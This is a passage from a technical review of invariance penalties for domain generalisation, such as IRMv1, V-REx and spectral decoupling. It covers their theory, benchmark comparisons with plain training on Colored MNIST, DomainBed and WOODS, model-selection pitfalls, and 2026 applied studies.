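Take μ = 0.1 and m = 1, and treat two features separately. The spurious one has a = 0.6 and γ = 1, and the stable one has a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. A stable feature can have a γ above zero because, for instance, its average may differ slightly between domains. The thresholds for λ₂ are 3.5 and 24, and the coefficients are these:

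| Penalty weight | Quadratic: spurious | Quadratic: stable | Quartic: spurious | Quartic: stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

At penalty weights between 3.5 and 24, the quadratic penalty removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one. With the quartic penalty, the ratio of the spurious coefficient to the stable one falls from 1.25 towards a limit of 0.125, so very large penalty weights mostly shrink both coefficients. The range between the quadratic penalty's thresholds depends on how strongly each feature predicts the label relative to how much it varies. If the stable feature had γ = 0.7, its threshold would be 3.4, and the quadratic penalty would remove it before the spurious one.

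### Which kind each method is

V-REx and IRMv1 are both quartic in the usual case. For V-REx, write the risk in domain e as L_e − c_e·β + ½q_e·β², where L_e is the risk of always predicting zero, c_e is E_e[XY] and q_e is E_e[X²]. The variance of the risks, up to a constant, is

−2Cov(L, c)·β + [Var(c) + Cov(L, q)]·β² − Cov(c, q)·β³ + ¼Var(q)·β⁴

If L_e is the same in every domain, the first remaining term is Var(c)·β², which is quartic in w and θ. Wang and colleagues therefore predict that V-REx steadily shrinks a spurious feature, with a small irregular tail from the later terms.

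In Problem A, once the predictor uses the stable input, only q_e differs between domains. The β² and β³ terms then vanish too, which is why the spurious coefficient fell only with the cube root of the weight. If L_e does vary, the first term is quadratic in the weights and can have either sign. When a feature is more strongly related to the label in domains with a higher L_e, using it brings the risks closer together, so V-REx favours using it. This happened in Problem B, where V-REx moved towards the spurious input.

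For IRMv1, the average penalty is

E[c²]·β² − 2E[cq]·β³ + E[q²]·β⁴

where E is the average over domains. The first coefficient is the average of c², not its variance, so near zero IRMv1 penalises any feature that predicts the label, including one with the same relation to it everywhere. The negative second term then lowers the penalty again for larger β, which creates the trap described above. Wang and colleagues predict that the coefficient may not fall steadily as the weight rises, and that it may drop sharply at large weights.

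Penalties that match the average representation across domains are quadratic, so they can remove a feature at a finite weight. With group DRO, reliance on a spurious feature should fall at first and then level off above zero.

Wang and colleagues do not analyse spectral decoupling or the information bottleneck, but both fit their formula. Adding (ν/2)·E[f²], the squared-error version of spectral decoupling, changes m to m(1 + ν). This penalty is quartic and divides every coefficient by 1 + ν, as it did in Problem A. The bottleneck penalty, which penalises the variance of the hidden feature wX, is quadratic. If both features have variance 1, its thresholds are 3.5 for the spurious feature and 2.4 for the stable one, so it removes the stable feature first because that feature has the weaker relation to the label. Without weight decay on θ, rescaling again makes the bottleneck penalty ineffective,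 and it removes neither feature.

### Tests of the predictions

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data from four training domains, with a stable feature, a spurious feature whose relation to the label reversed at test time, and four noise inputs. In the two-weight model, V-REx and the other quartic penalties gradually shrank the weight on the spurious feature, while matching the average representations reduced it to zero at a finite penalty weight. IRM's path was irregular, and group DRO's levelled off above zero, as predicted. ReLU networks with one, two and three hidden layers showed the same broad patterns, but the changes occurred at different penalty weights.

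The stable feature disappeared at smaller penalty weights with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192. In a small sample, even a stable feature has a slightly different average in each domain, and a penalty that matches averages penalises these differences as if they were real variation. The measured γ of the stable feature was 0.0286 with 256 examples and about 0.0005 with 8,192. Putting these values into the threshold formula, with the experiment's a = 0.6 and μ = 0.2, suggests that the penalty removes the stable feature at a weight of about 56 with 256 examples and about 3,000 with 8,192. More data per domain therefore widens the range of safe weights, but it does not stop ERM from using the spurious feature.

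The MNIST test used the same two classes of digits as Colored MNIST, with 25% of the labels flipped, but the spurious feature was a bright patch in one corner. The patch's correlation with the label was between 0.66 and 0.74 in the four training domains and −0.70 in the test domains. In one version, every domain contained the same digits with the same flipped labels, and only the patches differed. In the other, each domain had its own images, but a quarter as many.

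The results below are averages over five runs. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random image from the higher class above a random image from the lower class, so guessing gives 0.5. Because of the flipped labels, a model that recognised every digit correctly would reach 0.75 in the test domains.

| Images | Method | Response to the patch, relative to ERM | AUC for the digit's true class | AUC in the test domains |
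|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every domain | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same in every domain | V-REx, weight 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx, weight 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |

The first version strongly favours V-REx, because any predictor that ignores the patch has exactly the same risk in all four domains. The second is closer to real data. In that version, V-REx removed 91% of the response to the patch but was only slightly better than guessing in the test domains. A small remaining response can still change the ranking of images when the penalty has also shrunk the differences that come from the digits. Since the second version also had fewer images per domain, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of different images from that of smaller samples.

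The theory also predicts that the model takes much longer to recover from a small disturbance when the weight on a quadratic penalty is close to the value at which the penalty removes a feature. In the two-weight model, the measured number of recovery steps stayed within 0.6% of the prediction. However, the exact formula for β* holds only for that model. The γ values are also unknown in practice, and Wang and colleagues point out that data from a few domains cannot determine them without further assumptions.

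In another experiment, γ for individual features was misleading. One input contained the signal plus a background that changed between domains, and a second contained the same background with the opposite sign, so each input varied between domains but their sum did not. A penalty on each input separately broke up this stable combination, while a penalty that accounted for how the inputs varied together kept it. The second penalty used the true pattern of variation, which a real learner would have to estimate.

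### A fixed weight is not a constraint

A penalty weight looks like a Lagrange multiplier, the number that appears when one minimises the risk subject to a limit on the penalty:

minimise R(f) subject to P(f) ≤ ε

Minimising the risk R(f) subject to a limit on the penalty, P(f) ≤ ε, has the Lagrangian R(f) + λ·(P(f) − ε). The user chooses ε, and the solver finds λ, for example by raising it while P is above the limit and lowering it while P is below. With a fixed weight, the user chooses λ instead and finds out only after training how much penalty is left. Sener and Koltun note that optimising λ is intractable for large networks, so people use a fixed value instead.

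In a convex problem, some λ gives the same solution as any reasonable ε. In a non-convex problem, there may be no such λ. Suppose a learner can choose among three predictors:

| Predictor | Risk | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.24 + 0.6λ |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 + λ |

If the penalty is limited to 0.7, B is the best choice. But no fixed weight selects B, because its objective is lower than A's only when λ is below 0.1 and lower than C's only when λ is above 0.35. The solution instead switches directly from C to A at λ = 0.2. Adjusting λ during training doesn't solve this, because the solver would keep switching between A and C. A search over many weights can therefore miss a good compromise.

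Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, treat this as a multi-objective problem. Their method keeps the risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty separate, and looks for a predictor that cannot improve on one without getting worse on another. Using both penalties also rules out the false IRMv1 solution in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. If the model uses colour, IRMv1 requires a weight of 0.625 on shape, while equal risks require 1.25, so only a predictor that ignores colour can satisfy both.

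### Minimising the penalty without raising the training risk

Sener and Koltun suspect that joint minimisation does harm, based on results from WILDS, a benchmark of real shifts such as new hospitals and new camera sites. One method tested there, CORAL, penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the representation. Its gap between performance on familiar and new domains was smaller than ERM's on seven of nine tasks, but ERM did better on the new domains on seven of nine. Sener and Koltun conclude that CORAL reduces the gap, but that its higher training risk hurts performance on new domains more than the smaller gap helps.

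However, a smaller gap is weak evidence that a penalty works, because a method can narrow the gap just by doing worse on familiar domains. A model that guesses at random, for example, has no gap.

Their remedy is to minimise the penalty only among predictors that already minimise the training risk:

minimise P(f) subject to f minimising Σ_e R_e(f)

This is the limit of a very small penalty weight. Finding the true minimum of a network's risk is impractical, so they ask only that training approach a point where the gradient of the risk is zero. They prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, it does so if the average update at step t differs from the risk gradient by at most D/√t for some constant D.

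The practical algorithm, called satisficing domain generalization, works parameter by parameter:

1. Compute the gradient of the average training loss.
2. Consider two possible updates, this gradient and the same gradient with its sign reversed.
3. Give each update a probability that falls as the resulting penalty rises, and as the update's distance from each domain's own gradient rises. Average the probabilities over the domains, and repeat the calculation 25 times.
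4. Draw the update at random from these probabilities.

The distance has more influence as training goes on, so the updates approach those of ERM. IRM's usual schedule is the reverse, starting with plain training and adding a strong penalty later, because IRM has to allow a higher training risk.

Sener and Koltun tested their algorithm on seven WILDS tasks. Higher numbers are better, and each task has its own measure:

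| Task, in new domains | CORAL | CORAL with their algorithm | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 32.8 | 34.6 | 31.0 |
| Tumour slides | 59.5 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| Molecules | 17.9 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Satellite images, land use | 31.0 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Product reviews | 52.9 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Computer code | 65.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Satellite images, wealth | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The algorithm improved CORAL on every task. Sener and Koltun count six wins over ERM, but the figures show five, since ERM is slightly ahead on product reviews. Several differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

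The largest gain doesn't fit their explanation well. On the tumour slides, accuracy rose by almost 16 points in new domains but hardly changed in familiar ones (95.4% to 95.5%), so a lower training risk can't account for much of the improvement. On land use and product reviews, the method still performed worse than ERM in familiar domains, so in practice the constraint did not fully prevent the loss of performance there.

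When applied to V-REx, the algorithm raised average accuracy across the seven DomainBed datasets from 65.6% to 67.7%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. Much of the gain came from DomainNet, a large dataset where V-REx's accuracy had fallen to 33.6% and the algorithm brought it back to 41.8%. The average gain on the other six datasets was about one percentage point.

The algorithm needs a separate gradient for each domain in a batch, which increased the time per epoch on the tumour slides from 19 minutes to 72. Sener and Koltun gave all methods the same total training time, so their algorithm ran for fewer epochs. The extra time would be small with IRM, because IRM already computes gradients for each domain.

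Sener and Koltun say that their approach makes sense only when familiar and new domains don't compete, so that one model can do well on all of them. Colored MNIST violates this condition. Every predictor with the lowest training risk uses colour, so a method that allows no increase in that risk cannot learn the shape rule, however large its penalty on colour.

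## What comparisons with plain training show

The paper that introduced V-REx reports two accuracies for it on Colored MNIST, 68.7% and 52.1%. IRM shows a similar gap, with 66.9% and 51.8%. The higher figures are for one test domain, with settings tuned on that domain. The lower ones come from DomainBed, where settings are chosen using only the training domains and accuracy is averaged over three test domains.

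### Colored MNIST, tuned on the test domain

*Gradient Starvation* puts three of the penalties next to ERM, with averages over ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| SD | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Each penalty closes about nine tenths of the gap between ERM and a network trained on images without colour. The differences between the penalties are about as large as the variation between runs, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. In Ahuja and colleagues' test, which also involved tuning on the test domain, IB-ERM scored 50.2%, IB-IRM 67.7% and ERM 16.8%.

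The rows come from different experiments with unmatched settings. The IRM network had 390 units per layer and some weight decay, and its penalty weight jumped to about 91,000 after 190 of 500 steps. The SD network had 300 units per layer, no weight decay and 2,000 steps. The V-REx and grey-image rows match those in the V-REx paper, including the standard deviations, so they probably come from there.

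Even the ERM baseline depends on the set-up. This network's training accuracy of 91.1% is above the 85% that colour alone allows, so it must also have fitted some images whose colour predicts the wrong label. What it learned from their shapes can raise its test score.

### Averaging over test domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to compare methods under equal conditions on seven image datasets. For each method, the code draws 20 random combinations of settings, trains a network with each, and picks one network by a fixed rule. It runs the whole search three times to estimate uncertainty. Each domain takes a turn as the test domain, and the score for a dataset is the average over these turns. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method considerably outperformed ERM.

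The designers of V-REx ran it on the four cheapest datasets and took the ERM and IRM results from the DomainBed paper:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four visual styles) | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

The Colored MNIST scores look like random guessing, but a closer look at the three turns suggests something else:

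| Test domain (how often colour agrees with the label) | Agreement in the pooled training data | Rule with the best training accuracy | Its test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | Shape | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | Shape | 75% |
| 10% | 85% | Colour | 10% |

In two of the three turns, the relation between colour and label differs so much between the training domains that ERM learns shape on its own. Only the last turn tests whether a method can avoid relying on a misleading feature. The ideal accuracies average 53.3%. A network that reads digits slightly less than perfectly, with accuracies of 73%, 73% and 10%, averages 52%. The scores in the DomainBed table are therefore what we would expect if all three methods relied on colour in the hard domain.

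Averaging also makes a real success look small. If a method raises accuracy in the hard domain from 10% to 68.7% and changes nothing else, its Colored MNIST score rises by less than 20 points and its average over the seven datasets by less than 3. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues report only the 10% domain for their versions of the problem because, they write, including the other two would only dilute the result.

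### Why validation picks the wrong penalty weight

V-REx succeeds in the hard domain with other settings but fails there under DomainBed's rules because of the rule for choosing among the 20 networks. Averaging can't explain this difference.

*Train-domain validation* holds out part of the data from each training domain and selects the network with the highest average accuracy on it. A network that ignores colour can reach at most 75% on this held-out data, while predicting from colour alone reaches 85%. A penalty weight that makes the network ignore colour therefore lowers the score used for selection.

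The search will almost always include a network trained with a weaker penalty. WOODS, which follows DomainBed's procedure, draws the weights for IRM and V-REx from between 0.1 and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If the risks are measured as error rates, the V-REx objective is lower for a classifier that uses shape than for one that uses colour only when the weight is above 80. Nearly half of draws fall below 80, and the chance that all 20 fall above it is about two in a million.

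A strong penalty doesn't prevent the problem either. IRM and V-REx usually start with a phase of plain training, during which the network learns colour and has high validation accuracy. If the rule can also choose among checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), it will tend to pick one from that phase.

On Colored MNIST, more validation data from the training domains would make the accuracy estimates more precise, but networks that use colour would still score higher. Holding out a whole training domain for validation doesn't help either, because a network that learns colour in one training domain does well in the other.

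*Test-domain validation* instead selects the network with the highest accuracy on a held-out part of the test domain. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues consider only the final checkpoint of each run, so test-domain accuracy cannot be used to decide when to stop training. They say this method is never a valid way to select a model in practice, but it shows whether a training method can produce a good model at all. Its results are an upper estimate of what a user without test data could get.

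Yuan and colleagues' rule is to discard penalty weights that barely change training. This compromise needs no test data, but it assumes that the penalty is worth the loss in training accuracy, which the validation data cannot confirm.

### All four penalties under one protocol

The Spurious-Fourier data in WOODS allow a direct comparison of all four penalties. Each half-second signal combines a low frequency (2 or 4 Hz), which corresponds to colour, with a high one (7 or 9 Hz), which corresponds to shape. Each domain has 4,000 signals, and every method trains the same small recurrent network.

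Gagnon-Audet and colleagues first checked that the network could learn the stable feature, the high frequency. Without label noise or a spurious feature, it classified every signal correctly. When they trained it with ERM on all three domains, including the usual test domain, it reached 74.5% on the test domain, close to the 75% limit. A low score in the main experiment therefore can't mean that the high frequency is too hard to learn.

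They then searched 20 combinations of settings for each method, three times over. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Train-domain validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| IRM | 10.3% | 58.8% |
| V-REx | 10.4% | 63.7% |
| IB-ERM | 9.2% | 18.7% |
| SD | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Group DRO | 10.1% | 21.5% |

Both columns come from the same searches. The IRM and V-REx searches produced networks that mostly relied on the stable feature, but train-domain validation selected others that relied on the spurious one. In the right-hand column, V-REx closes about 83% of the gap between ERM and the 74.5% that ERM reaches with the test domain included, and IRM closes 75%.

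IB-ERM scores less than seven points higher than ERM, and the standard error of IB-ERM's score is about four points. This fits the theory, which provides no guarantee for IB-ERM when the stable features are only partially informative, as they are here.

Two further datasets replace the signals with short videos of four coloured digits. The task is to decide whether the current digit and the previous one add up to an odd or an even number. In one dataset, the link between colour and label differs between videos, and in the other it differs between frames of the same video. With train-domain validation, all the methods again score about 10%. With test-domain validation, the accuracies are these:

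| Where the colour link changes | ERM | IRM | V-REx | IB-ERM | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between videos | 30.3% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 28.1% | 27.4% |
| Between frames | 28.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

IRM and V-REx clearly beat ERM here, as Gagnon-Audet and colleagues point out, but guessing would score 50%. A network that gives every frame the same answer also scores about 50%, and its IRM and V-REx penalties can both be zero. Test-domain validation would select such a network over one that follows colour and scores 10%. These results show that the penalties stopped the networks from relying on colour, but not that the networks learned to read the digits. ERM with access to all three domains scored 68.4% in the hard domain of the first dataset, so it was possible to do better than guessing there.

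### Spectral decoupling: 68.4% or 10.0%

IRM and V-REx do well on both Colored MNIST and Spurious-Fourier when tuned on the test domain. Spectral decoupling does well on Colored MNIST but is no better than ERM on Spurious-Fourier.

The penalty weight is an unlikely cause. In *Gradient Starvation*, a weight of 0.00002 worked on Colored MNIST, and WOODS searched between 0.00001 and 0.1. On average, three of every 20 draws fall within a factor of two of 0.00002, although the best weight for signals may be different.

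The timing of the penalty is a more plausible explanation. In *Gradient Starvation*, the penalty started only at step 450. WOODS tunes the length of the plain-training phase for IRM and V-REx, but for SD it lists only the penalty weight as a setting to tune. Timing could matter a great deal because SD's benefit on this type of problem has to come from the path training takes, not from the minimum of its objective.

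The final-checkpoint rule might also put SD at a disadvantage. If the stable feature outweighs the spurious one only at an intermediate stage, before the network moves on towards the minimum of the objective, the last checkpoint will come after that stage.

The two experiments also differ in their data and networks, and neither paper varies the delay to see whether it explains the gap. Adding the delay to WOODS's search would be a simple test. Until then, the 68.4% shows only that SD can work on this type of problem with the right settings. It is weaker evidence than the results for IRM and V-REx, which also hold on a second dataset.

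### Sleep recordings, sign language and sensors

On real time-series data the order of the methods changes almost completely. WOODS includes five tasks where the test domain is a new machine, age group, research group, set of signers or device. Each domain takes a turn as the test domain. With train-domain validation, the average accuracies are these:

| Task | New domain | ERM | IRM | V-REx | IB-ERM | SD |
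|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages (CAP) | Recording machine | 62.8% | 58.7% | 48.6% | 63.2% | 60.8% |
| Sleep stages (SEDFx) | Age group | 67.3% | 62.7% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| Imagined hand movements | Research group | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Words in sign language | Signers | 53.4% | 45.0% | 46.8% | 57.3% | 50.7% |
| Physical activity | Phone or watch | 84.4% | 82.9% | 83.2% | 83.5% | 85.6% |
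| Average | | 66.4% | 62.6% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 66.2% |

V-REx, the best method on Spurious-Fourier, is the worst of the five here. IB-ERM has the highest average, but only by 1.2 points over ERM.

Better model selection would not bring IRM or V-REx up to the level of ERM on these tasks. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also selected models by *oracle train-domain validation*, which uses the training domains to choose a checkpoint from each of the 20 runs and then the test domain to choose among the runs. They introduced this rule because the final checkpoint of a run on real data is often badly overfitted. The averages rise to 68.3% for ERM, 69.2% for IB-ERM and 68.8% for SD, but only to 63.2% for IRM and 60.6% for V-REx. The searches on these tasks apparently contained no good IRM or V-REx networks, whereas those on Spurious-Fourier contained good networks that train-domain validation missed.

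V-REx falls surprisingly far below ERM, given that the two are nearly the same at a small penalty weight. The search budget may be part of the reason. Both methods are tuned with 20 random draws of their settings, but V-REx needs a suitable penalty weight as well as a good learning rate and batch size, and on average only about three of its draws have a weight below 1. Using the same number of draws for every method is fair in terms of computing time, but it favours methods with fewer settings.

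That probably doesn't account for a loss of 14 points on the CAP sleep recordings. Another likely reason is that some domains are harder than others, and V-REx penalises the resulting differences in risk just as it penalises those caused by a spurious feature. The people recorded on machine C were 73 years old on average, while the averages for the other four machines were between 26 and 37. Even when ERM trains on data from all five machines, it reaches only 63.4% on machine C, compared with 77% to 79% on the others. When machine C is among the training domains, V-REx can equalise the risks by doing worse on the other machines.

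The results for individual machines fit this explanation. V-REx scores 6 points below ERM when machine C is the test domain, and 10 to 23 points below when machine C is one of the training domains. But this evidence is weak, because every method has low accuracy on machine C, which leaves V-REx less room to fall below ERM.

The gains from SD and IB-ERM are most convincing on the second sleep dataset, where both beat ERM in all four age groups. ERM scores 5.2 points lower there than training on every age group does, and SD recovers about half of that. This agrees with Pohjonen and colleagues' finding that SD did better on ordinary differences between hospitals than on a shortcut they had added to the images. On sign language, IB-ERM gains 3.9 points, but the corresponding gap is 33 points and each method's standard error is about 2 points.

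WOODS has two more tasks where every domain is present in training and the score is the result on the worst domain. In predicting electricity demand, ERM had an error of 397, IB-ERM 394 and V-REx 415. In recognising emotions in conversations, IB-ERM scored 59.9%, V-REx 59.4% and ERM 57.7%, with standard errors of up to 1.9 points. IRM scored 55.9% on this task with settings chosen for the best average accuracy and 58.9% with settings chosen for the best worst-domain accuracy, so the choice of validation rule made a larger difference than the choice between IRM and ERM.

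In tasks of this kind, it is also unclear what counts as plain training. Methods that average risks over domains give examples in small domains more weight than pooling does, and this alone could improve the worst-domain score. To check, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also trained ERM without regard to domains. Ignoring domains raised the worst-case error on electricity from 397 to 410 under one validation rule but lowered it from 404 to 396 under the other, so the extra weight for small domains had no consistent effect.

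### Applied studies from 2026

The DomainBed and WOODS results date from 2020 to 2022, and their absolute accuracies are now out of date. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues noted in 2022 that large pretrained models such as CLIP had considerably improved performance on images from new domains. Two studies from 2026 test the penalties on newer problems, and both report gains over plain training.

Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, applied IRM to drilling for oil, gas and geothermal energy. A drill bit can stop completely, then break free and spin at several times the speed of the motor at the surface, which damages the equipment. Sensors near the bit are expensive, so the researchers trained networks to predict how severe the effect is from one minute of surface measurements. They trained on six wells from four fields and tested on three wells from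 two other fields.

They compared IRM with a plain network and with an adversarial method, which trains the representation so that a second network can't tell which well the data came from. They also fine-tuned the plain network on the first 10% of labelled data from each test well. The table gives the distance between the predicted and true curves, so lower is better:

| Test well | Plain network | IRM | Adversarial method | Plain network, fine-tuned |
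|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

IRM lowers the error on every well, by 8% on average. Yahia and colleagues also report that the new methods detect 60% of severe episodes, compared with 20% for the plain network. Detecting severe episodes may matter more to a drilling crew than the average error.

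The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, however, because the two networks also differ in architecture. The IRM network has several extra layers between the recurrent part and the output, while the plain network has only a single output unit after the recurrent part. Some of the gain could come from those layers, and training the larger network with a penalty weight of zero would have shown how much. The paper averages the errors over five runs but doesn't report their spread.

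The best penalty weight among 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 1,000 was 1, far below the tens of thousands that IRM needs on Colored MNIST. At this weight the penalty may act as a mild correction to ERM, though its strength also depends on the scale of the label.

The drilling study also shows how difficult validation is in practice. Yahia and colleagues held out two whole wells at a time to choose the main settings for the adversarial method, and used the same settings for the IRM network. The validation error was low when the held-out wells resembled the training wells and higher when they didn't, so the team repeated the search with three different pairs. Validating on whole wells is better than validating on held-out minutes from the training wells, but only if the held-out wells differ from the training wells in the way that future wells will.

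Fine-tuning took about a minute and a half and did at least as well as IRM on all three wells. It needs labels from the new well, so it doesn't solve domain generalisation. But when a few labels are available, fine-tuning on them may help more than training with a penalty.

Cheng tested IRM and V-REx on a language model with seven billion parameters. The model learned to reason from worked solutions that a larger model had written. To create domains, the larger model rewrote each problem in four settings, mathematics, medicine, law and science, while keeping its logical structure. Cheng's own method compares the gradients from the four versions and weakens the parts of each update on which they disagree. These are the accuracies on unfamiliar domains in four reasoning benchmarks:

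| Method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% | 60.8% |
| V-REx | 69.8% | 64.9% | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| Cheng's method | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% | 71.6% |

IRM improved on plain fine-tuning by an average of 3.0 points and V-REx by 3.5, with standard deviations of less than one point over three runs. Both penalties also helped on familiar domains, so the study shows no trade-off like the one on Colored MNIST. IRM increased the training time per epoch from 2.3 hours to 3.8, and V-REx increased it to 3.6. Cheng found IRM sensitive to the learning rate.

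These gains don't show that a penalty beats ERM on the same examples. In the same paper, Cheng also trained on all four versions of each problem and averaged the gradients, which is ERM on the rewritten data. Accuracy was 75.1% on ARB, 70.4% on LogiQA 2.0 and 78.4% on ReClor, more than 5 points higher than V-REx on each. If IRM and V-REx trained on the same rewritten problems, the penalties reduced accuracy. If they trained on other data, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the data.

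Cheng's method, changed only to train on problems from a single setting, scored 65.8% on ARB, almost the same as plain fine-tuning. So most of the improvement from 65.1% to 79.4% came from the variety of the examples, and the rest from how the method treats the gradients.

Cheng also measured how much such scores rise when different versions of one problem appear in both the training and the test data. This overlap inflates scores because a model can recognise a logical structure it saw in training. Splitting the data this way raised the accuracy of Cheng's method on ARB from 79.4% to 89.2%, a larger change than IRM or V-REx made on any of the four benchmarks.

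## Where the common form stops explaining results

Another reason IRM and V-REx often fail to beat plain training on real data is that a large network can fit every training example, which brings both penalties close to zero whatever features the network uses.

### Penalties on a network that fits everything

Take a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, and let m be an example's margin, its label (+1 or −1) times its logit. The risk in a domain and the derivative that IRMv1 squares are

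R_e = E_e[ log(1 + e^(−m)) ] and ∇_w R_e = −E_e[ m / (1 + e^m) ]

Both shrink exponentially as the margins grow. The table gives the penalties when every example in one domain has the same margin. The V-REx column assumes that the margins in a second domain are larger by 1, and the last column assumes balanced classes.

| Margin | Risk | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty | Squared logits (SD) | Variance of the output |
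|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.057 | 0.0015 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 0.0000045 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000002 | 100 | 100 |

A network that classifies most images by colour and memorises the exceptions has the same training risk and penalty as one that classifies them by digit shape. Spectral decoupling and a bottleneck on the output still constrain the network, because their penalties grow with the margins. But these penalties also depend only on the logits, so they limit the network's confidence without identifying which feature it uses. A bottleneck on an earlier layer does depend on the features, though rescaling them can shrink its penalty.

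In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis prove a general version of this for IRMv1. If the training risks add up to δ or less, then in every domain

‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ≤ 2·L·δ

where L limits how fast the derivative changes as w changes. To see why, suppose the derivative has size g. Moving w by g/L then lowers the risk by at least g²/(2L), and since the risk cannot fall below zero, g²/(2L) is at most the current risk. L grows with the logits, but under cross-entropy it grows no faster than their square, while the risk falls exponentially. The bound also matters before a network has memorised anything. If the training domains are so alike that a spurious feature gives a low risk in all of them, the penalty is low as well.

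*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves the stronger result that, even in a very simple setting, any learning rule that fits all the training data with a positive margin, however small, violates the invariance conditions. A better penalty cannot help in that setting as long as the network still fits every training example. Wald and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that deliberately leaves some training examples unfitted, and proved that it finds an invariant classifier in the same setting.

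### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis try to get more out of a few similar domains by extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty in the way that MM-REx extrapolates risks. That requires a quantity that is an average over examples, whereas IRMv1 squares an average. They therefore square the derivative for each example first:

J_e = E_e[ (∂ℓ(w·Φ(x), y)/∂w)² ], taken at w = 1

J_e is never smaller than the original penalty. One new method penalises the worst extrapolated mixture of the J_e, and another penalises their sum plus their variance.

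The first test used linear data with five causes of the label, five effects and two training domains. One parameter sets the spread of the causes and the noise in the effects. It was 0.2 in the first domain and varied in the second. These are the mean squared errors in the weights on the causes:

| Parameter in the second domain | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-mixture version |
|---|---|---|---|
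| 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

Extrapolation helps in every row. But a predictor with all weights set to zero would have an error of 1, so none of the methods does better than ignoring the inputs when the domains are most similar.

The variance version did better on images, with a much larger network. It raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS it scored 75.9%, compared with 75.5% for IRMv1 and 76.7% for ERM. The worst-mixture version scored 72.7%, probably because its gradient jumps as MM-REx's does.

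The new penalties still have the problem that motivated them. When every margin is 10, each example's derivative is tiny, and J_e and the IRMv1 penalty are both 0.0000002. J_e also has a flaw that IRMv1 lacks. It is above zero for the stable predictor whenever the label is noisy, so the variance version penalises the predictor it should find. In the linear test, with half the squared error as the loss, J_e for that predictor is 0.2 when the parameter is 0.2, and 20 when the parameter is 2.

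During the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy was lower than that of the new versions, whose penalties stayed higher. Yoshida and Slavakis take this as a sign of overfitting to the training domains. IRMv1's test accuracy was still 34 points higher than ERM's, so its penalty must have influenced training before it fell close to zero.

### Resistance to label noise

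Some of the advantage of IRM and V-REx may come from memorising less. Qiao and Low found that the two methods resist wrong labels, and they also explain how memorisation can lead ERM to rely on a spurious feature. They study a linear classifier that can fit any labels because its inputs, most of which are pure noise, far outnumber the training examples. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights.

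Suppose the stable feature always gives the true label, the spurious feature gives it with probability γ, and noise flips a share η of the n labels. A classifier based on the stable feature has to memorise the ηn flipped examples. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorise more, and the difference is

n·(1 − γ)·(1 − 2η)

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the stable feature fits ten more examples than the spurious one without label noise, and five more when noise flips a quarter of the labels. If the spurious feature needs smaller weights, that advantage can outweigh so small a difference in fit. This is more likely with label noise and less likely with more data.

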